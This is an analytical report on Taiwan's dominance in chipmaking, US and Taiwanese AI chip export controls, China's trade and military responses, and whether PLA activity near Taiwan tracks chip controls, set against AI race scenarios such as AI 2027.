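TSMC had a record 72.5% of the world foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Foundries make chips that other companies design. The 72.5% figure includes many older kinds of chip, but for the most advanced chips, Mint's *‘No more wafers’* puts TSMC's share above 90%, with Samsung and Intel as its only competitors. Nearly all of the most advanced production is in Taiwan.

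A finished AI processor also needs advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory. TSMC does all of its advanced packaging in Asia, so even chips from its American factory have to travel to Taiwan before anyone can use them. The world's largest packaging and testing company, ASE, is also Taiwanese, as is Foxconn, Nvidia's largest maker of AI servers. Some of Foxconn's factories are in other countries, so less assembly happens on the island than its nationality suggests. Still, Chatterjee (2026), in *Is Taiwan’s AI engine on fire?*, reports that data-processing machines, a category that includes servers, made up 33.5% of Taiwan's exports from January to August 2026. Those exports were worth about $192 billion.

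TSMC is building a second base in Arizona. Its planned investment there has grown from $12 billion in 2020 to $265 billion, which would cover ten factories, two packaging plants and a research centre, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). Only the first factory is producing chips. The second should start volume production of 3-nanometre chips (smaller numbers mean newer technology) in the second half of 2027. TSMC will begin moving equipment into the third in September 2027, according to Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). It broke ground on the fifth on 4 December 2026 but did not say when production will begin, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

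At the ceremony, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that less than 2% of the cutting-edge chips Americans use were made in the United States, and that this would rise to 40% and then 50%. But TSMC is expanding in Taiwan too. It plans to more than double its 2-nanometre capacity in 2027 and open 3-nanometre factories in Tainan in 2027 and 2028, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). The American share will therefore rise more slowly than the construction in Arizona suggests. Until the packaging plants open, chips from Arizona will be of little use in a crisis that closes Taiwan's ports and airports.

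China is much further behind in making chips than in making models. Wang Guo-chen, a researcher at a Taiwanese economic institute, told a parliamentary hearing in November that China's chip technology is five to ten years behind, and that this is why its computing power is a year behind. The Chinese foundry SMIC has made 7-nanometre chips since about 2022 without the extreme ultraviolet machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Its older machines must repeat many steps, which raises costs and spoils more chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, and that it might make working chips between 2028 and 2030. An American official estimated in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, when Nvidia was selling millions.

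### Four years of American controls

The present controls began in October 2022, when the United States required licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the tools for making advanced ones. The chip rule covered only chips that were above set limits for both processing speed and the speed of exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia designed versions for China that exchanged data more slowly. A second rule, in October 2023, covered those versions and also required licences for sales to about 40 other countries that might pass chips on to China. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20. In December 2024 the United States extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which AI processors need, and added 140 companies to its trade blacklist.

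The United States then both tightened and loosened its controls on chip exports. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited chip sales to most of the world, but the Trump administration said in May that it wouldn't enforce the rule. The Trump administration also stopped sales of the H20 chip to China in April 2025, then allowed them again that summer in return for a share of the revenue. In January 2026 it began considering licences for a stronger chip, the H200.

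The latest rule, released on 16 November 2026, covers computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives companies headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units on the American government's scale. That equals about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, at about 15,800 units each, and is a small fraction of what a developer needs to train a frontier model. The rule also applies to chips already in a foreign data centre if the owner starts renting them to Chinese customers. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) calls it the Trump administration's most significant effort so far to regulate AI exports.

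### How Beijing has replied

The table lists Beijing's main responses alongside the American and Taiwanese controls that came before them. Beijing usually describes its measures as ordinary regulation, so the evidence that they are responses is often their timing.

| Control | Beijing's reply | Type |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022: American licences for AI chips and chipmaking tools | Complaint to the World Trade Organization in December | Statement and legal complaint |
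| October 2023: wider American chip rule | Permits for graphite exports, announced three days later | Trade measure |
| December 2024: American controls on memory, 140 companies blacklisted | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States, announced the next day | Trade measure |
| June 2025: Taipei puts Huawei and SMIC on its control list | Condemnation, then in July a ban on dual-use exports to eight Taiwanese entities | Statement, then a possible trade reply |
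| September 2025: American blacklist extended to majority-owned subsidiaries | Much wider rare-earth controls in October | Trade measure |
| June and October 2026: Taipei's plan to punish AI chip exports | Condemnation | Statement |
| November 2026: American rule on rented computing | Condemnation and a threat of countermeasures | Statement |

Global Times' *Taiwan region reportedly mulls new chip sales ban on Chinese mainland* (2026) mentions Beijing's ban on dual-use exports to eight Taiwanese entities directly after Taipei's export-control listing of Huawei and SMIC. But the ban may have had little to do with chips, since the eight entities worked mostly in aerospace, drones and shipbuilding, and Beijing announced it as Taiwan began its annual military exercise.

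Military responses are much harder to identify. Beijing has said its large named exercises were responses to political events such as speeches and visits, but it does not explain most patrols. A few extra flights after a new rule on chips could be a response or a coincidence.

China's strongest replies have been restrictions on mineral exports. It dominates the supply of rare earths and gallium, so restricting them hurts the United States without risking a war. In November 2025 the two governments suspended the blacklist extension, the wider rare-earth controls and the gallium ban for about a year. The gallium suspension was due to end in late November 2026, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in that article, thought Beijing should avoid bringing back the rare-earth controls because that would wreck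 the truce while Xi still hoped to settle matters with President Trump. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) say that the new chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and shifting politics in Washington could all test the improved relations.

China has less reason to use its armed forces while it can pressure Washington through trade. That could change if its customers found other suppliers. In October 2026, Beijing denied reports that TSMC was asking its suppliers to look for alternatives to Chinese rare earths, and said that China's controls regulate exports without prohibiting them, according to Global Times' *Chinese mainland spokesperson slams reports of TSMC asking suppliers to assess alternatives*. Wang thinks this pressure is already limited because some Chinese provinces depend on rare earth exports.

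### Taipei's own export ban

Taiwan does not yet treat unauthorised exports of AI chips to China as a crime, so prosecutors have to charge suspected chip smugglers under other laws. Taiwan's Public Television Service reported from the November hearing that the list of controlled goods for China covers 12 types of equipment for making wafers but not the chips themselves.

In October 2026 the economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said that Taipei would add AI servers and the most advanced chips to the list, making it a crime to ship them to China without permission. The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China* quotes him as linking the plan to commitments in Taiwan's trade agreement with the United States. He didn't say when the change would take effect. Offenders would face up to five years in prison and a fine of about $92,500, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit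 AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*.

Members of the governing Democratic Progressive Party have proposed a separate bill that would set prison sentences of up to ten years and fines of NT$5–10 million. It would also cover key materials, components and equipment, and goods that reach China through a third country. The economy ministry says it respects the bill and is working on its own list, according to United Daily News. The newspaper also quotes the economist Liu Meng-chun, who sees the change mainly as a declaration of policy and expects enforcement to fall short.

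The effect on China's chip supply may be small, since American rules already apply to chips that TSMC makes with American technology. But this time Taipei itself is responsible for the decision. In June a spokesman for Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office said the plan was "driven by the attempt to seek the U.S. supports for its secessionist agenda", according to Xinhua's *Taiwan's DPP slammed for reported plan to tighten AI chip exports* (2026). Chinese law provides for force against secession, so describing the plan this way could turn a trade dispute into a dispute about sovereignty. There's little sign of that so far. The same spokesman invited Taiwanese companies to invest on the mainland, and in October Beijing replied mainly with trade figures and a promise of greater self-reliance.

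### Seizing the factories

China would gain most from taking TSMC's factories intact. Chinese engineers can already design AI chips, and their main difficulty is getting enough of them made. A working TSMC under Chinese control would solve that problem and take the same capacity away from American companies.

China could gain chip production by invading Taiwan only if the factories still worked afterwards, which is very unlikely. They need uninterrupted electricity, very pure water, and chemicals and spare parts from Japan, Europe and the United States. ASML's machines need regular maintenance by specialists, and Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable them remotely. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the factories unable to operate. He had an obvious interest in discouraging an attack, but the factories' dependence on foreign suppliers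 supports his claim.

TSMC's buildings might survive an invasion better than its supply chain. After a powerful earthquake in April 2024, the company had more than 70% of its equipment running again within ten hours, and its extreme ultraviolet machines were undamaged. But it had electricity, suppliers and willing staff, and an occupying army might have none of these. China might learn something from captured equipment and documents, but much of TSMC's advantage is the experience of its engineers, many of whom could flee or refuse to cooperate.

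### Destroying or isolating them

In AI 2027, Chinese hawks want to remove the West's advantage in chips. China could do that without landing troops in Taiwan. It could destroy Taiwan's chip factories with missiles, or stop them for a while with a cyberattack on the electricity grid. Hitting the packaging plants would also cut off chips made in Arizona, which are sent to Taiwan for packaging.

An attack of this kind makes sense only if the United States would lose more than China, Washington wouldn't respond by bombing Chinese chip factories, and the loss would come soon enough to affect the AI race. New factories in Arizona will gradually reduce what China could gain, which is a reason for a hostile government to act early. But China's dependence on foreign chips should fall as its own production improves, which is a reason to wait. Which effect is stronger depends on how fast each country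 expands its chip production.

If Beijing blockaded Taiwan to gain leverage, it would need the chip factories to keep working, since it would be threatening to stop production and offering to let it continue. It might demand looser export controls, or political concessions unrelated to chips. U.S. officials might be tempted by a deal on chips if they thought of chips mainly as an export.

But a blockade is a clumsy way to control the flow of chips. Chips are light and valuable, so they leave mostly by air, and China would have to turn back or inspect cargo planes as well as ships. Taiwan imports almost all its energy and stores less than two weeks' supply of natural gas, so a complete blockade could shut down the chip factories before either side had agreed to anything. China would lose too, since it imported $216.3 billion of goods from Taiwan in the first nine months of 2026, or about $790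 million a day, according to Xinhua's *DPP's push for cross-Strait decoupling doomed to fail* (2026). The threat of a blockade also works only if Washington would rather bargain than escort ships and aircraft through it.

### Using Taiwan to show resolve

The remaining route could lead to a crisis even if Taiwan made no chips. Two governments quarrel over a stolen model or a cyberattack, and each moves forces towards Taiwan as a signal, because its forces already operate there and the other side is watching. Each government would have to connect the other's movements with the quarrel, although similar movements happen near Taiwan for many other reasons. If one government mistook the other's ships for the start of a blockade, the signal could start a war over Taiwan that both sides had wanted to avoid.

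Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the day the rule on rented computing was due to take effect. According to Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*, Xi warned that relations could suffer if the United States mishandled Taiwan, but the Chinese account of the meeting did not mention chip controls. Beijing had grievances over both issues but did not publicly link them. However, this was only one meeting, and Xi had good reason to keep Trump friendly at the time. The meeting might have gone very differently after the discovery of sabotage at a Chinese laboratory.

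### What each country would lose

Losing Taiwan, like a chip embargo, would stop the supply of new chips but leave the old ones running. Let S be a country's compute today, G the compute it would otherwise have in a year, and t the share of its new chips that comes from Taiwan. If it loses those chips for the whole year, it ends up with:

S + (1 − t)(G − S)

Suppose American compute would normally grow from 100 to 250 in a year, with 80% of the new chips coming from Taiwan. Without those chips, the United States would add only 30 instead of 150 and end the year with 130. At its earlier rate of growth, it would have reached 130 after about three and a half months, so it would finish the year about eight and a half months behind schedule. That delay is about as long as the American lead in models, though models also improve through better methods, and China would lose chips as well.

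To use current figures, the table starts with stocks of 72 for the United States and 10 for China, their percentage shares of the world's new AI compute since 2022. Xinhua reports that China's "smart computing power" reached 2,592 exaflops (a measure of calculations per second) in September 2026, up 146% in a year, which implies about 1,050 exaflops a year earlier. The table assumes that both countries would grow at this rate, although the American rate may differ. The Taiwanese shares are also assumptions.

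| Country and share of new chips from Taiwan | Start | After a normal year | After a year without Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 80% | 72 | 177 | 93 |
| United States, 95%, because Arizona's chips can't be packaged | 72 | 177 | 77 |
| China, 0% | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| China, 50% | 10 | 25 | 17 |
| China, 90% | 10 | 25 | 11 |

The United States starts with about seven times as much compute as China. If it lost 95% of its new supply for a year and China lost half, the ratio would fall to about 4.5, and China would add about seven units of compute for every five the United States added. At the same rates, the ratio would fall to about 3.4 after a second year. But if Taiwan instead supplied 90% of China's new chips and 80% of America's, losing that supply would raise the ratio to about eight.

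If two countries' chip stocks are growing at the same rate, a war that cuts off supply from Taiwan would make the one that depends more on Taiwan for its new chips lose ground to the other, whatever the size of their stocks. China's dependence is hard to measure because much of it is hidden. Nvidia chips come from Taiwan whether Chinese companies buy them legally, smuggle them or rent them abroad. Huawei also obtained large numbers of processors from TSMC through an intermediary before Washington ordered TSMC in late 2024 to stop supplying such chips to Chinese customers. Export controls push China to make its own chips, which reduces what it would lose in a war.

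### The silicon shield

The journalist Craig Addison popularised the term *silicon shield* around 2000 for the idea that chips protect Taiwan. The argument is that an attack would cut off chips to the whole world, including China, so Beijing has a strong reason not to attack and other countries have a strong reason to help Taiwan. China's trade with the island supports the claim about Beijing, and American officials' anxiety about depending on Taiwan supports the claim about other countries.

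The opposing argument is that the shield deters China only while China can get the chips. Chinese customers accounted for about a fifth of TSMC's revenue in 2019 but only 7% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Global Times. If export controls cut China off completely, an attack on the factories would hurt its rivals without reducing its own supply. In the worked example of preventive war, suppose that losing access to Taiwan's chips made up a third of the war's cost to the attacker. If controls had already taken that access away, the cost would fall from 0.3 to 0.2, and the attacker would fight once the chance of being overtaken reached 26%, instead of 44%.

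A third is probably much too high, since a war would also bring military losses, sanctions and the risk of nuclear escalation. China still buys many Taiwanese chips that the controls don't cover, for cars, phones and factory equipment. Further controls could weaken the shield a little, but they are unlikely to make an attack attractive by themselves.

Moving production to Arizona makes the United States less vulnerable to pressure over Taiwan, but it may also weaken the shield by giving the country less reason to defend the island. Chinese commentators make this argument too, warning that Washington will leave a "hollowed-out island" behind. Taiwanese companies seem to think they have little choice but to move production abroad. According to The Straits Times' *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles* (2026), Tien Wu, ASE's chief operating officer, said so at a trade show in September, after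 Foxconn's chairman had urged companies to make things "with Taiwan, not in Taiwan". New factories will open in Taiwan in 2027 and 2028, so dependence on the island will last for years.

In 2021 Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed in the US Army War College's journal that Taiwan should try to deter a Chinese invasion by planning to destroy TSMC's factories if one occurred. Taiwanese officials have rejected the idea. The threat could deter a government that wanted to capture the factories, but if Beijing's aim was to deny chips to the United States, destroying the factories would help achieve it.

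It is still unclear how much chips matter to Beijing's decisions. Beijing claimed Taiwan, and fought over islands that Taipei held, decades before TSMC existed, so chips can't have caused the dispute. The long peace since that fighting doesn't prove that chips prevent a war, because American forces, the difficulty of an invasion and the hope of peaceful unification could each explain the peace.

### A war that starts for other reasons

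China could attack Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AI, though critics say that forecasts such as AI 2027 treat a conflict there mainly as a consequence of the AI race. China might think that Taiwan was moving towards formal independence, Xi might want unification in his lifetime, or American forces might be busy in the Middle East. Xi has told the PLA to be ready for a war over Taiwan by 2027, but that does not mean he has decided to start one. A war for any of these reasons could begin before either the Chinese or the American government believed that AI would decide the balance of power.

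The risk of a war over Taiwan matters more now that some forecasters expect AGI in the 2030s, because a later date leaves more time for a war to start. If the chance of war were 2% each year, a number made up for illustration, the chance of a war would be about 4% within two years and about 15% within eight. A forecast of AI progress that assumes an uninterrupted supply of chips leaves out this risk.

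Such a war would probably slow AI everywhere. Estimates of how long the rest of the industry would take to recover from losing TSMC range from about 20 months to 15 years. The longest estimates were made before much of the chip plant construction in Arizona, so they may be too pessimistic. The war could also change how safely countries develop AI. In the less disastrous ending of AI 2027, the leading American company can slow down and make its systems safer because it has far more compute than its Chinese rival. If the loss of Taiwan narrowed the gap between the two countries, both might feel unable to slow down. Governments already at war would also be much quicker to treat data centres as military targets.

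## What do military movements near Taiwan respond to?

If a dispute over AI led one government to send warships towards Taiwan, the other would have to work out that the dispute was the reason. Beijing's public explanations would be little help, because they usually cite Taiwanese separatism and foreign support for it. Beijing has not publicly tied any exercise to chip controls.

### How moving forces can send a message

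Threats and promises are easier to believe when they are costly signals. Fearon's 1997 article *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* distinguishes two kinds, *tying hands* and *sinking costs*. A government that ties its hands suffers only if it later backs down. A government that sinks costs, for example by building a base, incurs them immediately, whatever happens next. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, but this also makes war more likely because it is harder to back down.

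Suppose a government wants a concession worth 10 but would never fight for it, and sending a fleet would win the concession half the time. Sending the fleet gains 5 on average, so if backing down did no harm, a bluffer would send it unless the deployment cost more than 5. If the deployment cost only 2, a bluffer would hold back only if it would lose more than 6 by backing down after a refusal. A rival therefore learns little from a cheap deployment about whether a government would fight, unless withdrawing would also hurt that government.

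The political scientist Branislav Slantchev pointed out in 2005 that moving military forces, unlike making a speech, also changes the likely result of a war. Ships that arrive early are ready to fight, so the government that sent them has more reason to carry out its threat. But the other side can't tell from the ships alone whether they were sent to impress or to attack.

On this reasoning, routine patrols are weak signals, because PLA pilots have to train somewhere and training near Taiwan probably costs little more than training elsewhere. A named exercise is a stronger signal because Beijing announces it publicly. It is still a limited one, since Beijing sets the end date and can stop on schedule without seeming to retreat.

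Chinese military thinking separates these purposes less neatly than Fearon does. *Weishe on the Water* (Carraway, 2026) describes *weishe*, a Chinese concept that covers both deterring an opponent and coercing one. The navy contributes to *weishe* through exercises, deployments, displays of advanced weapons and operations that restrict shipping.

### What Taiwan counts

Most of the figures come from Taiwan's defence ministry, which began publishing reports on Chinese flights in September 2020, according to *2022 in ADIZ Violations* (Lewis, 2023). The ministry counts *sorties*, or single flights, so an aircraft that flies twice is counted twice. It also reports how many flights crossed the median line or entered the air defence identification zone, and how many naval vessels were nearby. Since May 2024 it has also counted "official ships", mostly coast guard vessels.

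The ministry issues a press release for each *joint combat readiness patrol*, in which Chinese aircraft and warships operate together. *Less Politics, More Military* (Tang, 2025) reports that, according to the PLA's newspaper, these patrols test how well the services can fight as one force. The press releases give lower numbers than the full-day reports. On 4 November 2026, for example, the release listed 14 aircraft and the full-day report listed 21.

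The data have several gaps:

- The early figures covered only flights east of the median line, according to INDSR's *The Evolution of the Patterns of the CPC’s Maritime Patrol Aircrafts*, a study from a Taiwanese defence institute.
- The format of the reports has changed over the years, for better and worse, as FPRI's *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) notes.
- Taiwan applies its identification zone only east and south of the median line, according to TaiwanPlus' *Why Does China Intrude Into Taiwan's Air Defense Identification Zone?*
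- The ministry doesn't say which agency operates each official ship.
- It can report only what it detects and chooses to publish, and China publishes no daily count to compare it with.

Even so, the changes are too large for the method to explain. FPRI counted 972 flights into the zone in 2021, 1,738 in 2022 and 1,703 in 2023. *Tracking China's Increased Military Activities in the Indo-Pacific in 2025* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), counted 3,764 in 2025, 22.4% more than in 2024, which implies about 3,075 in 2024. The study dates the jump to May 2024, when Lai became president. The monthly average from then until the end of 2025 was 129% higher than from January 2022 until he took office.

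Flights around Taiwan then fell by about half, from 3,603 sorties between 1 January and 19 August 2025 to 1,763 in the same period of 2026, according to Ho and Morris (2026) of the Asia Society. The share that crossed the median line or entered the zone was 71.3% in both years, so the PLA flew less often but in much the same places. Naval activity hardly changed, but sightings of official ships rose from 183 to 457. An analyst who looked only at aircraft would have concluded that tension was easing, even as China's coast guard began regular patrols east of the island.

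### The major episodes

The first two crises over Taiwan involved fighting over Kinmen, an island close to the mainland that Taipei held. The PLA began shelling it in September 1954, and the United States signed a defence treaty with Taiwan that December. In 1958 the PLA fired hundreds of thousands of shells at the island, and American warships escorted supply convoys. American commanders planned for nuclear strikes on Chinese bases, but President Eisenhower insisted on using conventional weapons first.

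The third crisis, in 1995–96, was mostly a series of exercises and missile tests. For years afterwards, PLA activity was mainly training within the strait and along China's coast, according to ASPI's *China’s military coercion of Taiwan*. After Taiwan elected Tsai Ing-wen president in 2016, Chinese bombers began long flights that sometimes circled the island.

The table covers the main episodes since 1995. Counts over two days can include the same ship twice.

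| Date and name | Scale | Beijing's stated reason | Preceding political event |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1995 to March 1996 | About ten ballistic missiles, plus landing exercises | Normal training; state media accused Taiwan's president of splitting the country | President Lee Teng-hui's visit to the United States; later, the approach of Taiwan's first direct presidential election |
| August 2022 | 11 ballistic missiles; 446 flights in the month | Response to Pelosi's visit | Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House, visits Taipei |
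| April 2023, Joint Sword | Up to 91 aircraft in a day; an aircraft carrier | Warning to separatists and "external forces" | President Tsai meets the next Speaker in California |
| May 2024, Joint Sword-2024A | 46 naval vessels over two days | "Punishment" for separatist acts | Lai's inauguration |
| October 2024, Joint Sword-2024B | 153 aircraft, 111 of them in the zone | Warning to separatists | Lai's National Day speech |
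| April 2025, Strait Thunder-2025A | 135 flights and 38 naval vessels over two days | "Stern warning" to separatists | Lai calls China a "foreign hostile force"; the US defence secretary visits Japan |
| December 2025, Justice Mission 2025 | 207 flights over two days; 27 rockets | Warning against independence and foreign support | Record $11.1 billion American arms sale |
| October and November 2026, no name | More than 100 vessels at the peak | "Routine" carrier training | No single event; summits and a Taiwanese election were approaching |

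Justice Mission covered a larger area than any other recent named exercise. The PLA practised closing Taiwan's main ports, and the exercise affected 857 international flights, according to Lin and colleagues. The Maritime Executive's *China Conducts Live-Fire Exercises in Taiwan Strait* (2025) reported that the PLA's rockets landed closer to the island than in previous exercises. But the PLA did not repeat its 2022 firing of ballistic missiles over Taiwan, and it kept its aircraft carriers away. So no single number is a good measure of how threatening an exercise is.

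TRT World quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman who attributed the Strait Thunder exercise to the Taiwanese authorities' pursuit of independence. Beijing usually explains its exercises in similar terms. These explanations show which issues Beijing wants to connect with its exercises, but it could have chosen the dates for other reasons and added the explanations later.

### Visits, arms sales and training schedules

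Analysts found Chinese flights near Taiwan easier to explain when there were fewer of them. According to Global Taiwan Institute's *Assessing the Patterns of PLA Air Incursions into Taiwan’s ADIZ* (2021), the largest early flights followed high-profile visits, cabinet changes or defence plans. The Diplomat's *Explaining the PLA’s Record-Setting Air Incursions Into Taiwan’s ADIZ* (2021) found no correlation between the flights and American arms sales, although Beijing cited arms sales when it broke its silence about 149 flights in the first four days of October 2021.

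A later article, The Diplomat's *Are ADIZ Incursions China’s New Response to US Arms Sales to Taiwan?* (2022), examined 11 arms sales and found no military response to the first ten. After the last sale, which was mostly spare parts for tanks and other vehicles, ten PLA aircraft entered Taiwan's air defense identification zone. The PLA was averaging about three flights a day into the zone at the time, so one busy day after one of 11 sales could easily be chance.

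China's military response to a visit also depends on who is visiting and where. Nine American congressional delegations went to Taiwan in the year after Pelosi's visit, and the flights linked to them were much less threatening, according to The Diplomat's *Since the Pelosi Visit, China Has Created a New Normal* (2023). Lai, then vice-president, stopped in New York and San Francisco in August 2023. Global Taiwan Institute's *One Year Later* (2023) counts only 26 median-line crossings on the two days linked to that trip, and argues that Beijing reacts more strongly when a senior American goes to Taiwan than when American and Taiwanese officials meet in the United States.

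Liang (2024), in *A Study on the Correlation Between U.S. Arms Sales to Taiwan*, tested these ideas statistically, using monthly flight counts from September 2020 to June 2023. The regression included trade between Taiwan and China and marked the months with American arms sales, laws friendly to Taiwan or visits by American officials. Visits had a statistically significant link with flights, while arms sales and laws did not. (Arms sales did become significant in combination with trade dependence.)

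The data cover only 34 months, and August 2022, when Pelosi visited, had by far the most flights, so her visit could account for much of that result. Monthly totals also can't show whether the flights came before or after a visit. In a second analysis, Liang concluded that arms sales were a necessary condition for conflict. But Liang marked arms sales as present in all four years compared, including the one classified as calm, so they would have appeared necessary whatever the PLA did. Liang didn't include chip controls in either analysis.

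By 2025 the flights had become harder to connect with events. Tang found 248 median-line crossings that January, a record for the month, although Lai had avoided provoking Beijing and nothing else had happened that would normally explain them. In *Military Implications of PLA Aircraft Incursions in Taiwan’s Airspace 2024*, Ma and Tang (2025) think the air force facing Taiwan was probably already flying as much as it could in peacetime. If so, it could add few flights to show anger.

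Attrill (2026), in *Chinese Drills Near Taiwan Aren't a Signal*, reviewed PLA activity throughout 2025. He found that it fell during typhoons, Chinese holidays and an important party meeting, but often had no clear connection with events in Taipei or Washington. It didn't fall noticeably before Taiwan's recall votes that summer, when restraint might have helped the Kuomintang. He argues that even the Strait Thunder and Justice Mission exercises followed the PLA's training schedule, because such complex operations can't be prepared within a few days of an event.

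Lin and colleagues give politics a larger role. The "A" in Strait Thunder-2025A suggested that a second exercise would follow, and many observers expected it after Lai's speech in October 2025. Lai left out the phrase that Beijing most dislikes, Washington was cautious about Taiwan at the time, and no exercise took place. Justice Mission came later, after the record arms sale. These accounts are compatible if the PLA prepares exercises on its own schedule and political leaders decide whether and when to hold them. A government could then respond to an event within days by using a plan prepared months earlier.

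### Has any movement followed a chip control?

Chinese military activity followed nearly every major American or Taiwanese technology measure, but something other than the measure usually explains it better. The table lists the main measures and the Chinese activity after them.

| Technology measure | What Chinese forces did next | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022: first American chip controls | No large exercise; a one-day strike drill on 25 December | American defence law with aid for Taiwan, signed on 23 December |
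| 17 October 2023: wider American chip rule | A carrier sailed through the strait on 9 November | It also did so in May, June and December |
| 2 December 2024: controls on memory, 140 companies blacklisted | About 90 ships deployed from around 9 December, without an announcement | Lai's stops in Hawaii and Guam |
| 13 January 2025: AI Diffusion Rule | Patrol on 14 January, with drones circling Taiwan | About one patrol a week that month |
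| June 2025: Taipei puts Huawei and SMIC on its control list | 74 aircraft on 19–20 June | A British warship crossed the strait on 18 June |
| 29 September 2025: blacklist extended to subsidiaries | October had the fewest flights of the year | A national holiday and a party meeting |
| October 2026: Taipei's plan to ban AI chip exports | More than 100 vessels at sea by early November | Regular autumn exercises and approaching summits |
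| 16 November 2026: rule on rented computing | About four aircraft a day until 20 November, then a patrol on 21 November | Patrols took place every six to nine days that month |

The December 2024 deployment best fits the idea of a military response to American controls, because it began about a week after new ones were announced. But Lai had just returned from a Pacific tour with stops on American territory, and a Taiwanese security official said Beijing had started planning the operation in October. Beijing had also responded to the controls the day after they were announced by banning mineral exports to the United States.

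Tang could find no political cause for the record number of crossings in January 2025, so someone looking for a connection to AI could misread the timing of events that month. The AI Diffusion Rule came out the day before a patrol in which drones circled Taiwan, but the PLA would have had to organise the patrol overnight for it to be a response to the rule.

Taipei's October 2026 plan is harder to rule out as a cause, because a very large fleet was at sea soon afterwards. But Beijing responded to the plan mainly with trade figures, and the deployment involved three of the PLA's regional commands, so it probably took longer to prepare than the few weeks after the plan came out.

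Patrols are so frequent that one occurring soon after an event is poor evidence of a response to it. If patrols happened at random four times a month, about 86% of two-week periods would contain at least one. Large named exercises are better evidence because they are rare. There were six between August 2022 and December 2025, so the chance of one beginning in any given two weeks was about 7%.

None of the six exercises began within two weeks of the technology measures in the table. If exercises were unrelated to chip controls, this would happen about two-thirds of the time. If one measure in five provoked an exercise, it would still happen about a quarter of the time. The record is strong evidence that Beijing doesn't usually respond to chip controls with exercises, but it doesn't rule out an occasional response.

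The result also depends on which measures are counted. On 25 March 2025 the United States blacklisted more than 50 Chinese organisations, including parts of the server maker Inspur, and the exercise Strait Thunder began a week later. Adding that date would give one match in seven, which is still not unusual. Justice Mission, however, came three weeks after President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell a stronger chip to China.

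### The flights during Computex

Military activity that happens to coincide with a public event can easily look like a message, as it did during Computex, the annual computer trade show in Taipei. Executives from Nvidia, Intel and other AI companies attended from 2 to 5 June 2026. Taiwan reported 79 Chinese warplanes nearby during those four days, and the PLA held a joint patrol on 3 June, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese military hovered as global executives flocked to Taiwan tech show*. China's defence ministry did not respond to questions about the activity.

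The patrol alone is unremarkable, because the PLA had held four in May, on the 1st, 6th, 19th and 25th, according to QOSHE's *China's Navy Is Shifting Pressure Beyond the Taiwan Strait* (2026). At that rate, a four-day event would have a little over a 40% chance of coinciding with at least one patrol.

The number of aircraft is more unusual. Connell (2026), in *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update*, reports 208 flights for all of June. The four days of Computex had about 20 flights a day, compared with five a day for the rest of the month. But Beijing was also in a dispute with Japan and the Philippines at the time. On 28 May the two countries announced talks on their maritime boundary, and on 1 June China sent coast guard ships to patrol east of Taiwan. Ho and Morris think the talks were the immediate trigger and legal pretext for the patrols, though probably not the underlying reason.

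Nobody has shown that the flights were a response to the boundary talks either. They could have been training. The first four days of November had even more flights, 111, without a trade show. An unusually high count is a reason to look for a cause, but it doesn't show that the week's most newsworthy event was the cause.

### October and November 2026

China began large military drills in the western Pacific in the second half of October 2026 without announcing them, according to Toyo Keizai's *中国軍100隻超が台湾周辺･西太平洋で｢領域拒否｣の軍事演習を展開* (2026). A senior Taiwanese security official said that more than 100 naval and coast guard vessels were in the region at one point in early November. The official also said that the drills included simulated attacks on cities and on other countries' forces, and that a submarine had fired an intercontinental missile from the Yellow Sea into mainland China. The naval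 deployment was larger than the one for the Justice Mission exercise.

The Straits Times' *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say* reported that the official called this "silent intimidation". By this account, Beijing wanted to frighten Taiwan and other governments before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, while avoiding the diplomatic protests that a named exercise would cause. A foreign intelligence source also thought the silence was deliberate, but added that China normally holds drills late in the year, when the weather is calmer. Beijing said its carrier was on "routine" exercises not directed at any country.

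When China holds an exercise without public comment, it sinks costs but does not tie its hands, in Fearon's terms. It pays for the fuel and the wear on its ships, but it has made no public demand that it would be embarrassed to abandon. Governments with satellites would still notice the fleet, but they would have to guess what China meant by it and might disagree.

*What China's Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn't* (Yang, 2026), a CSIS analysis, concludes that the surge was probably several overlapping operations, not one coordinated exercise. *PLA Watch #27* (Morris, M'Ba and Ho, 2026) instead describes it as one of the PLA's largest exercises in the region. The Taiwanese official also thought it was coordinated, because ships from China's eastern, northern and southern commands took part.

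Other activity that autumn suggests how several operations could overlap. Nearly 300 aircraft gathered at 11 bases in China's western desert, where 80 to 100 are normally present, according to Indian Defense News' *China Concentrates J-20 Fighters And H-6 Bombers In Massive Air Exercise* (2026). This was very likely Red Sword, an air force exercise the PLA has held before. The buildup began in mid-October, far from Taiwan.

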